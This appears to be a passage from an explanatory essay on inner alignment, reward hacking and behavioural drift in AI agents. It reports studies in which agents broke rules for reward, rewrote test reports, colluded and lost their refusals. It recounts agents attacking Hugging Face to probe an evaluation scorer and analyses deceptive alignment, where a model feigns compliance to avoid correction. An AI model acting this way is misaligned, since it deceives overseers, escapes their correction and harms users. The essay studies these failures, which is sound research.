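If something like this happens, the slow learner is training the fast one to take the drug, not just failing to correct it. The reward signal no longer tracks what it evolved to track, so the misalignment is between natural selection and the reward system, as with the fetishes that Sotala mentioned. More frequent updates would make the problem worse.

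Anorexia, Scholl's candidate, fits better as a failure within the brain, although its causes are disputed and include genetic and metabolic ones. A person keeps getting better at eating less, and the outer signals that the body needs food don't change the goal, possibly because someone who avoids eating seldom has the experiences from which the slow learner could correct the habit. Treatment usually includes supervised meals to restore the person's weight, so other people bring about the experience that the person has learned to avoid.

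## What happens in language models that learn while they work?

Developers usually stop the outer learner before they release a language model, but the released model can still adapt in three ways, which differ mainly in how long the changes last:

| Inner learner | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | the text that the model reads | until the conversation ends |
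| Stored memory | notes on past work, which a program adds to later prompts | until someone deletes the notes |
| Self-training during use | the weights | until someone restores the old weights |

Self-training is a borderline case. It can use reward to change the weights, as the outer learner does, but the system makes up its own tasks or chooses its own lessons, so developers have less control over what it learns.

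### One refund, three explanations

Suppose a customer-service agent starts giving refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The outer reward may have been flawed, which would be a failure of outer alignment. The developer trained the agent on customer ratings, and generous refunds raised those ratings.

The inner objective may have misgeneralised. The developer rewarded fair decisions, but every customer in training who asked for a refund deserved one. "Decide fairly" and "refund anyone who asks" therefore earned the same reward, and the agent learned the second.

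Or the agent may have judged claims correctly when the developer released it, then drifted after one undeserved refund brought a top rating. The agent would have kept a record of this in its memory and followed that record in later decisions.

Two tests can distinguish these explanations. The first is to erase the agent's memory and start a new conversation. If the undeserved refunds stop, they came from drift. If they continue, the second test is to score them with the original training reward. If they score higher than a polite refusal, the reward is flawed. If they score lower, that suggests a misgeneralised objective. The explanations can also combine, since an agent that learned to pursue ratings in training may drift after a single refund that happens to earn a high rating.

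Researchers don't always separate the three explanations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The paper mostly discusses the first explanation. People want many things from a model, such as truth, safety and tone, but training compresses them into a single score. A valid proof and a made-up argument with the same final answer can then earn the same reward, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. A better score would help with this, but not necessarily with an objective that differed from a good score, or with what a memory accumulated after training.

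### Do language models learn from reward in context?

If an agent's weights are frozen, experience can change its behaviour only if the agent learns from the text it reads. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to train a network to do this, using a method called algorithm distillation. They recorded the complete learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, from beginner to expert, and trained a network to predict each next action from the history so far. To predict the later actions well, the network had to continue the improvement in the history. With its weights frozen, it then improved on new tasks by itself, even on bandits where the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so it can't have just memorised which arms were good.

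Laskin's group trained its network for this purpose. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) claimed that ordinary language models can already do it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, a program added the attempt and a number labelled "Reward" to the prompt. In one version, the researchers alternately asked the model for something new and for the best answer given the highest rewards so far. The answers improved as the record of attempts grew, and the method did better than others in which the model criticises its own work in words. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the rewards or shortened the record. They found similar gains in creative writing, competition mathematics and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

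In the number game and the writing task, the model was rewarded according to its own evaluation of its answers. Scholl worried about this situation, where a learner improves by its own estimate of success. The model still got better at the real task, presumably because checking whether a calculation makes 24 is easier than finding one that does. If checking an answer is as hard as producing one, the model's estimate of its success could rise without its answers improving.

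A later study casts doubt on whether the reward causes such gains. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kind of record but falsified the rewards. In the most extreme version, they inverted the rewards, so a program that passed 90% of its tests was shown with a reward of 0.1, and one that passed 10% was shown with 0.9. A learner that tries to maximize the reward it sees should then write worse and worse programs.

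Changing the rewards had little effect on how much Qwen-3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved. The model worked for 50 episodes on each of two sets of coding problems and for 10 episodes on ScienceWorld. With true rewards, it clearly outperformed a version that saw no record of earlier episodes. It improved almost as much with flipped rewards, and its learning curve was practically the same with random rewards or none.

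Kwon and colleagues then gave six models a fixed record of five attempts per problem and compared the effects of true, random and flipped rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without a record. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. True rewards gave the best result in only 14. This count probably makes rewards look slightly less important than they are, because the researchers counted ties as evidence that the reward didn't matter. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still give the best result by chance in at least a third of the 147 combinations that improved. They did so in less than 10%, probably because many scores were equal.

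Another of their tests shows what the models were doing instead. They put ten earlier attempts into the prompt and counted how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the same program again:

| What the prompt contained | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The problem and ten attempts | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The problem, ten attempts and true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

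Seeing an attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, and this effect was strongest for the worst attempt. Adding the rewards shifted these likelihoods slightly in the right direction. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward had about 14% as much influence as the presence of the attempt. Attempts with shuffled or corrupted content helped as much as real ones, as long as they belonged to the same task.

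If this is typical, the inner objective of such a model is closer to "continue in the manner of the record" than to "increase the reward". These objectives lead to similar behavior while the record is good, but when it is bad, the model may repeat the mistakes in it even if they are labelled as mistakes.

The result may not apply to every task, though. A model that has read a lot of code can often judge a program without being told its score. In the two-choice task that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama, the model could learn which route was better only from the rewards, and its choices did follow them. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and medium-sized models, and larger ones may make more use of rewards.

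### When following the rules costs reward

A flawed outer reward can be studied separately from drift. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which the reward is certain to be flawed. In one of them, an agent completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but nothing enforces the limit. For every task, Shen ran one solution that reaches the goal within the limit and another that breaks the limit and earns more reward than any permitted solution can.

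Shen then trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement, either on the amount of work done or on the same reward minus 1 for any attempt that broke a rule. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts:

| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit and gained from it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
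| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when allowed more requests | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained on work alone was better at its job, even when it had permission for everything it did. A developer who checked only the quality of the work would have concluded that the agent was improving. In another task, where the reward came from a report on software repairs, the reported score rose almost to the maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

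Shen verified that the violations earned reward, so the cause was a flawed outer reward. This was a failure of outer alignment, because the agent pursued what training rewarded.

Rules and reward don't have to conflict often for this to happen. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks had a tight limit, and in the rest the agent was allowed to send more requests. This agent broke the limit and gained from it in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent that had trained for the same amount of time only on tasks with a tight limit. With further training, its rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

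A small calculation suggests that mixing in tasks with a loose limit slows the agent's learning to ignore the limit but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that breaking the limit adds 0.2 to the reward. An agent that always sends as many requests as it can use then earns 0.2 more than an obedient one when the limit is tight, and the same when it's loose. If a quarter of the tasks have a tight limit, its average advantage is 0.05. This is smaller than 0.2 but still positive, and no task rewards the agent for paying attention to the limit.

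If every violation is caught, the penalty works when it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule, which is 0.2 in the invented example. If a check catches only a fraction c of violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.2/c, so a penalty of 1 is enough only when the check catches more than 20% of them. Shen's programs recorded every violation, but in real workplaces some may go unrecorded.

Agents trained with the penalty adjusted to the limit they were given. In one pair of tasks, an agent sent 9 requests under a tight limit and 17 when it had permission for more. The training also carried over to 32 new tasks in which the rules for releasing a piece of work changed midway. In those tasks, 89.1% of attempts finished without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on work alone. But when Shen added the penalty only after an agent had learned to break the rules, it only partly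 removed the habit.

Some violations seem to persist after they stop increasing the reward. In a software task, an agent trained on work alone repaired everything and obtained truthful passing reports, then rewrote the reports by hand, which the rules forbade. Shen found no attempt at this task in which breaking a rule earned more reward than the best permitted solution, so the reward for this task doesn't explain the rewriting. It looks more like a habit that was rewarded elsewhere and then spread. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe wider evidence that training on shortcuts can also lead to deception and the concealment of intent. If the training reward never favoured the new misconduct, a flawed reward has produced a misgeneralised objective, and correcting the reward on the original task may come too late to remove it.

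### Drift from easy problems

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that behave as intended at first and then change through experience. The agents' weights stayed frozen during these tests, and only the record in the prompt grew.

In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected net reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percentage points, on an easy problem, and by more than 10 points on a hard one. A sensible agent skips the tool on easy problems and uses it on hard ones when it expects a gain above 10 points.

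Before the experiment, the researchers had trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. One version learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool. The agents then worked through up to five easy problems before the researchers tested them on hard ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, on the assumption that a wrong answer earns nothing:

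| GRPO-trained agent on hard problems | Tool use | Correct | Reward as in training | Reward as in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No easy problems first | 57.3% | 59.2% | 0.88 | 2.47 |
| Five easy problems first | 17.2% | 45.2% | 0.54 | 1.97 |

This is drift, because the same weights behaved differently after five easy problems. GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model also used the tool less, though the untrained model lost less accuracy (from 54.8% to 50.3%) and ended up more accurate than the trained ones.

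Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interested strategies that experience has rewarded. That doesn't fit the results on hard problems, where the agent earned less by both the test's own reward and the training reward. A better explanation is that the easy problems were consistent with two lessons, "the tool isn't worth using" and "the tool isn't worth using on easy problems", and the agent applied the broader one. This is misgeneralisation again, but from a few examples in the prompt rather than from training. Giving the agent a record of five hard problems instead would help to show how much of the effect came from the problems being easy and how much from the longer prompt.

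In a second experiment, eight agents could each choose to collude. If at least t of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise the colluders lost 20%, while the others kept what they had. With t = 4, agents based on Qwen3-8B initially colluded 76.8% of the time. Training them against collusion with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced this to 57.1%. Using GRPO instead reduced it to 35.7%.

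Over three rounds, collusion rose again when the threshold t was 2 or 4 and fell when it was 6 or 8, often to almost nothing. This is unsurprising given the payoffs, because colluding breaks even on average when it succeeds half the time. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with probability 0.357, an agent that colludes succeeds 95% of the time for t = 2, 48% for t = 4 and 6% for t = 6. So the agents here seem to have responded to their payoffs, whereas the models in Kwon and colleagues' study mostly copied the record. But the agents here could also have worked out from the rules that a high threshold makes collusion risky, without learning it from the results.

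These settings are artificial. The prompts stated the payoffs, the training examples against collusion came from seven hand-made games, and "alignment" meant a narrow habit that the researchers had just taught. The training also did not always wear off. In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Agents trained by DPO to stick to their side kept doing so over six rounds, while untrained agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly conceded.

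### What a stored memory adds

A prompt disappears at the end of a conversation, but many agents keep notes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of agents that improve through their own work, including some with memories. One was a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which spent three rounds repairing real software and saved the strategies that it found useful. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes:

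| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced harmful code that worked as asked | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself. It helped, but not enough to restore the original behaviour. The notes came from ordinary programming work, so the agent had not been rewarded for writing harmful code. Perhaps a prompt full of advice on completing tasks makes the agent treat the next request as another task to complete.

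In a second test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions with good or bad feedback, then a new request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In one case, the memory suggested that patients liked reassurance, and the agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the memory, none did so in any case.

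That comparison makes this the best of these studies for identifying later drift. The weights and the requests stayed the same and only the memory changed, so a flaw in training alone can't account for the difference. But the researchers designed the cases so that the memory would mislead, so the 71.8% figure measures how easily a bad memory can mislead a model, not how often memories go bad in practice.

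A simulation of customer service provides a little evidence on this question. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

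This agent's behaviour changed, but its objective may not have. It might have pursued good ratings from the start without knowing that refunds produced them, like a bandit player who tries a new arm, gets a payout and keeps playing it. Alternatively, it may have been copying past actions from its record, as Kwon and colleagues' models did. One way to distinguish these explanations is to keep the refund in the record but change its rating from high to low. An agent that follows ratings should then stop giving refunds, while one that copies its record should continue.

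### When the system trains itself

The most persistent inner learners change their own weights. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model did worse on the safety tests after this training. The researchers tested two models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found a gradual decline, unlike the sudden change in the agent with a memory. A different self-trained agent, which operated a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and to avoid fraudulent websites.

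The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. But the reward was for correct programs and didn't depend on refusals, so nothing in training preserved them, much as selection let the reward for movement drift in Kanagawa and Doya's easier worlds. Losing refusals is drift relative to the original training, though it can also be seen as the result of a flawed reward in the new training. Some additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. The Absolute Zero models tested had started from models without the usual assistant training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a finished assistant's safety training would hold up.

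A system can also become less safe without any change in its model or memory, and without any part of it acquiring a new objective. In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to combine several calls to the same model on coding problems. The best arrangement it found generated three answers and selected one. On harmful requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A selector that always preferred a full answer to a refusal would therefore explain nearly the whole drop. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, including more harmful ones.

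### Agents that worked for a scorer

Researchers had arranged the settings for all these experiments. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

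The agents already had a way to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. They spent days trying to get around this check, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included one.

The models' behaviour changed in elaborate ways to suit what they believed about the score, so it is hard to describe them as following a simple habit that had earned reward in the past. This behaviour also fits Scholl's worry about inner learners that pursue their own estimate of the reward.

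This evidence doesn't show that the agents had a lasting objective of scoring well. The evaluation gave them a score to achieve, and an agent can adopt such a goal from its prompt and drop it afterwards. Many of the agents also had no honest way to pass, because their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not fully explain what caused their actions, and relied heavily on AI systems to read that reasoning.

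All three explanations remain possible. Earlier training may have rewarded agents for fooling their scorers. Training may instead have penalised such tricks but still left the agents with an objective of satisfying scorers, which then guided their behaviour in a new situation. Or the agents may have drifted during the evaluation, since they exchanged messages for days and adopted one another's plans. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, so drift during those few days in July is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, and the training reward would be the most useful thing to examine. The news site The Decoder reported that METR has since called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training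 and deployment produced them.

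## What changes as the inner learner becomes more capable?

The same objective leads to different outcomes in a more capable learner. An inner objective of satisfying the scorer would have done little harm in agents that couldn't break into another company's systems. Some effects of greater capability help alignment and others hinder it. A more capable learner can reach outcomes that a weaker one never finds, but it may also understand the outer reward better. It may be able to plan around its own training, and its choices may have more influence on the data it is trained on.

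### Reach

Suppose a learner can either forage or use a trick, which its inner objective values more than foraging:

| | Outer reward | Value by the inner objective |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1 | 1.2 |
| The trick | 0 | 2 |

A weak learner whose inner objective values the trick never finds it, so it forages and earns the full outer reward. A learner whose inner objective gave the trick no value would also forage and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor one objective over the other.

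Let c be the share of lifetimes in which the learner finds the trick. Its average outer reward is 1 − c and its average by the inner objective is 1.2 + 0.8c, so as the learner becomes more skilled, it does worse by the outer objective and better by the inner one. If c rises slowly during training, the outer learner can penalise the trick while it is still rare and reduces the outer reward only slightly. But if c jumps from 0 to 0.9 after training, perhaps because developers give the system better tools, the outer reward falls from 1 to 0.1 without the developers having seen any earlier decline.

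Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such drops. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid) and also recorded a "true" reward that the agents never trained on. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

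In one traffic simulation, the true reward was for short journeys, but the agents were trained to maximize average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher. With invented numbers, nine cars at 100 km/h and one stopped car average 90 km/h. That is faster than ten cars all moving at 80 km/h, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

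Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even in fully trained agents, so a positive correlation at one skill level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. But greater skill wasn't always harmful. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, which also raised their score.

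These agents pursued the reward they were trained on, so their failures were failures of outer alignment. They are analogous to inner alignment failures if we treat the flawed reward as the inner objective. The analogy is incomplete because the true reward never influenced these agents. In a two-level system, the outer learner would start to train against an exploit of the flawed objective once it became common.

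Later work suggests that stronger systems don't always exploit their rewards more. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though no model eliminated it.

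Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but part of it is probably a lack of skill. A model that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its parts work together leaves the same kind of gap as one that writes code only to pass the tests. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although program length explained only a small part of the variation. A stronger agent may therefore do better on any given task but still have as large a gap as before, because developers give it longer tasks.

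Other recent results also suggest that a model's size alone doesn't determine how much it exploits its reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still did so in 11.9% of cases with the best reward design and clean data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, since these also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%, which suggests that the difference came from training rather than size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning raised the reward that agents could observe without improving a hidden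 measure of safety, and sometimes made that measure worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the extreme case mathematically. An agent pursues a fixed reward that depends on outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. If the agent knows nothing about the world, it is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. If it knows the world very well, it brings about whichever outcome the reward ranks highest. Under the paper's conditions, that outcome is catastrophic unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what to value. At some intermediate level of capability, the agent produces valuable results.

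The proof assumes that the objective never changes, so it describes what an uncorrected inner objective could lead to in a very capable system. It doesn't address whether an outer learner would correct that objective before the system became that capable.

### Understanding

A more capable learner can also model the outer reward more accurately, which may keep it aligned. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network too small to represent the outer reward can only approximate it. Greater capacity removes this source of misalignment, but they expect it to make inner optimizers more likely.

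Capable learners also have less need for proxies such as the novelty bonus, and if training continues, the outer learner has a reason to remove a bonus that now reduces how much food the inner learner gets. A capable learner may also need less evidence. When payouts and flashes of light no longer occur together, it could notice after a few pulls and work out which of them its designers cared about.

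In the most favourable case, the inner learner's objective is to pursue its own best estimate of the outer reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment, because the objective points to a model of the reward that the learner can improve. As the learner came to understand the reward better, its objective would improve too, without any change to the weights. A fast inner learner would correct itself quickly, so the outer learner's slowness would matter much less. Its alignment would rely on its abilities, so it would be an exception to Soares's expectation that abilities will carry over to new situations better than alignment.

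This is a serious argument that capability helps, but it works only if the learner adopts the outer reward as its objective instead of just predicting it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between internalising the outer reward, which changes the inner objective, and modelling it, which only adds to what the learner knows. Evidence that a system understands its reward doesn't show which of the two has happened.

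In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) show how a model's understanding and behaviour can diverge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on flawed automatic tests and kept a complete set of tests for comparison. During training they repeatedly asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass. Two other language models scored its answers.

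After about 27 training steps, the model could judge whether a program was correct, and after about 47 it could predict whether the program would pass the tests. At about step 103 it began to explain how a wrong program could pass, but it did not start submitting such programs regularly until about step 164. By the end, it passed 86% of the flawed tests, while its pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at 49% and then fallen to 12%.

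A copy of the model made at about step 180 was trained on the complete tests instead. Within 20 steps, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6%. The measure of how well it understood the flaws hardly changed. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, the model took only 22 steps to start cheating regularly again.

This is partly good news for inner alignment, because the model's behaviour quickly changed to match whichever reward was in use. But correcting the behaviour didn't remove what the model had learned. The experiment covers only one kind of task, with deliberately flawed tests, and doesn't show whether the model had a lasting objective of passing them.

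A learner that does adopt the outer reward inherits every flaw in it. Suppose ten correct answers to a question score 1 each, and a scoring error gives one wrong answer 1.1. A learner that can only tell these eleven answers from lower-scoring ones, and picks among them at random, gives the wrong answer about 9% of the time. A learner that predicts the scores exactly always gives the wrong answer, because that answer scores highest. In this example, better understanding brings the inner objective closer to the outer reward but makes the result worse for the designers.

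### Strategy

A learner could also use its understanding of the outer reward to protect a different objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a learner earns outer reward during training because it expects updates to change its objective otherwise, and it stops trying to earn that reward once it no longer expects updates to do so.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that goes to one of two corners, A or B, in each of five episodes. The outer reward is for reaching A, but the robot's objective is to reach B in as many episodes as possible. Updates can change the robot only after the first and second episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, an update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times.

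This strategy makes sense only if the robot's objective extends beyond the next update. Suppose the robot values each episode at a fraction δ of the one before. Going to B immediately is worth 1, and waiting is worth δ² + δ³ + δ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if δ is above about 0.68. A robot that cares only about the current episode goes to B at once and gets corrected. One objection is that training that scores each episode separately gives a learner no reason to care about later ones. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it's unclear what would produce an objective that extends across episodes. They think it most plausible where actions have lasting consequences across episodes, or where good performance otherwise requires planning across them.

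The learner must also know that training selects for something, and have some idea what. Hubinger and colleagues describe how the learner could gain this knowledge gradually, since each piece of information about the outer reward can help it earn more of that reward. A system that reads about AI could also learn how developers train systems like itself. Developers could try to withhold this information, but many useful tasks require it or something close to it. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a model learned to predict the scoring, which supports part of this premise. But predicting a score is easier than understanding that low scores will change one's own weights, and a learner needs that understanding to plan around its training.

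Finally, the learner must expect the threat of modification to end. If it expects updates to continue forever, it gains nothing by waiting. A learner can't easily discover by trial and error that updates will stop, so it would need to infer this or start out thinking it possible. The belief needn't be true, because a learner that wrongly thinks its training is about to end has the same reason to wait.

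Even if a learner could meet all three conditions, training might not produce a deceptive one. A deceptive learner uses some of its computation to watch for a chance to pursue its own objective, while an aligned learner can use that computation on the task. Any pressure to save computation would therefore favour the aligned learner, but on a hard task the difference may be too small to matter. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that far more objectives fit the training data than match the outer reward in general. Once a learner pursues the reward for strategic reasons, its own objective hardly affects its behaviour in training, so training does little to change that objective. The objective that persists is then more likely to be one of the many that don't match. This argument depends on the learner becoming strategic before training has corrected its objective, and on training not favouring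 simple or natural objectives that happen to match.

Here the difference in speed works against the outer learner. A deceptive inner learner may misjudge the outer reward at first and make mistakes that lead to corrections. Whether it ends up aligned depends on whether these corrections change its objective before it learns to avoid them. If the learner keeps memories between episodes, it can improve its model of the reward between updates, while each update changes the weights only slightly. An update may also improve the learner's planning without changing its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis of these dynamics speculative.

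The "behavioral selection model", published in December 2025, treats deceptive alignment as one of several motives that training could favour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model is a way to work out which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that help those same patterns survive into deployment. There are three prominent answers. A fitness-seeker wants high reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. A schemer wants influence in deployment because it would serve some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as flattering users, that happened to score well in training.

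If a kludge, a schemer and a fitness-seeker are all good enough at earning reward, they behave alike in training, so the outer learner can't distinguish them by their scores. They may act very differently later. In a new situation with no scorer, a kludge may keep flattering people, while a schemer looks for ways to gain power. A fitness-seeker may find creative new ways to obtain reward. Capability matters most for the schemer and the fitness-seeker because both plan from a goal, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar plan competently.

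The model can't determine which motive training will produce when several earn the same reward. It also leaves out other influences, above all the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which may turn out to be their main cause. The follow-up expresses regret that these omissions weren't stressed. Human motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection, and the follow-up predicts something similar for AI systems that remember, communicate and keep learning. In experiments, some language models have recognised evaluations and adapted their behaviour to them, but these results don't show how often ordinary training would produce a lasting hidden objective.

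### Influence over training data

Reinforcement learning learns from what the learner does, so the learner's choices affect its own training. Suppose a network assigns each action a number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average change that training makes to the logit of action a. It is proportional to

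π(a)(R(a) − V),

where π(a) is the probability of the action, R(a) is its reward, and V is the average reward under the current policy. With two actions, this formula reduces to the slope p(1 − p)D from the example with flashes.

If two actions beat the average by the same amount, but the network takes one of them half the time and the other once in a million times, training reinforces the rare action half a million times more weakly. In 100,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the rare action never comes up.

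This keeps a system from learning harmful tricks that it almost never tries. But if an inner objective already favours such a trick, training is unlikely to correct that objective, because it hardly ever penalises the trick. This is why training didn't correct the foraging learner.

Mei and colleagues prove that training eventually finds the best action, however rarely the network takes it at first. After t updates, the remaining loss is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the network gives the best action during training. If c is one in 1,000, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 after 100 million updates. If c is one in a million, the same guarantee takes 100 trillion updates. Training can be faster than this, but the proof also assumes that each update uses the exact average reward, while real training estimates it from attempts. A capable learner that reliably recognises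 and avoids certain actions can make c very small, which weakens the outer learner's control over it.

Researchers disagree about whether a model could go further and deliberately steer its own updates to preserve its objective, a hypothetical behaviour called gradient hacking. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019, but one of the simplest early proposals for how it might work fails. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* notes that Hubinger, who introduced that proposal, no longer endorses it.

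*Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) argues that ordinary training leaves a model almost no room to protect its objective from change. Gradient descent calculates how every weight contributes to the error and changes them all at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If part of a network makes the results worse to protect an objective, the update weakens that part, its inputs and its effect on the output together. Gradient descent also has no memory of earlier results and doesn't look ahead, so a model can't influence an update by making later results better or worse in response. Evolution gives less protection against a learner that guards its own objective, since it accepts any change that helps and doesn't adjust every part of an organism in the best direction.

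The essay describes failed attempts to build simple examples by hand, but allows that the failure may reflect a lack of imagination. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion at the open research group, in which participants found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A few failed attempts are modest evidence, especially about systems more capable than the people who made the attempts.

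The argument also applies mainly to training on fixed data, where the model's behavior doesn't affect what it learns from next. The 2023 essay makes an exception for reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs influence its later training data. Even there, to steer its training deliberately, the model would have to predict how particular data will change its weights. Researchers can't do this well, so a system that knows no more than they do probably can't either. But because researchers understand the process poorly, it is also hard to rule out that a more capable system could do it.

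A learner can influence its training data without any such knowledge, as the tree-chopping agent did when it cleared its grids and left itself little to learn from.

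## What would keep the two objectives together?

Developers can still correct a system that influences its own training data, provided they can reliably score what it does. Jan Leike builds on this idea in *What is inner alignment?*, where he proposes resuming training whenever conditions change.

### Retraining with a reward that developers trust

In Leike's bandit, the player who follows the wrong number earns almost nothing once the two numbers differ. If training continues on the new arms with the correct reward, the outer learner can use that low reward to change the player's behaviour. Leike concludes that retraining reduces inner alignment to the problem of scoring behaviour correctly, which developers have to solve anyway for outer alignment.

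To retrain a system in this way, developers need reliable ways to evaluate its behaviour after release, because those evaluations supply the new training signal. They also need to detect when the tasks have changed, so that they know whether they can still trust the system and the reward. Where mistakes could be seriously harmful, they need safe exploration, in which the system avoids dangerous situations until an update has taught it how to handle them.

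A change from the training conditions can be hard to detect. Suppose that every customer who asked for a refund in training deserved one, but 5% of later requests are undeserved. A reviewer who checks 20 later requests at random has a 36% chance of seeing no undeserved ones. Checking 100 reduces that chance to 0.6%. If only one request in 10,000 is undeserved, a reviewer who checks 100 still has a 99% chance of seeing none. Detection also depends on the reviewer judging each claim correctly.

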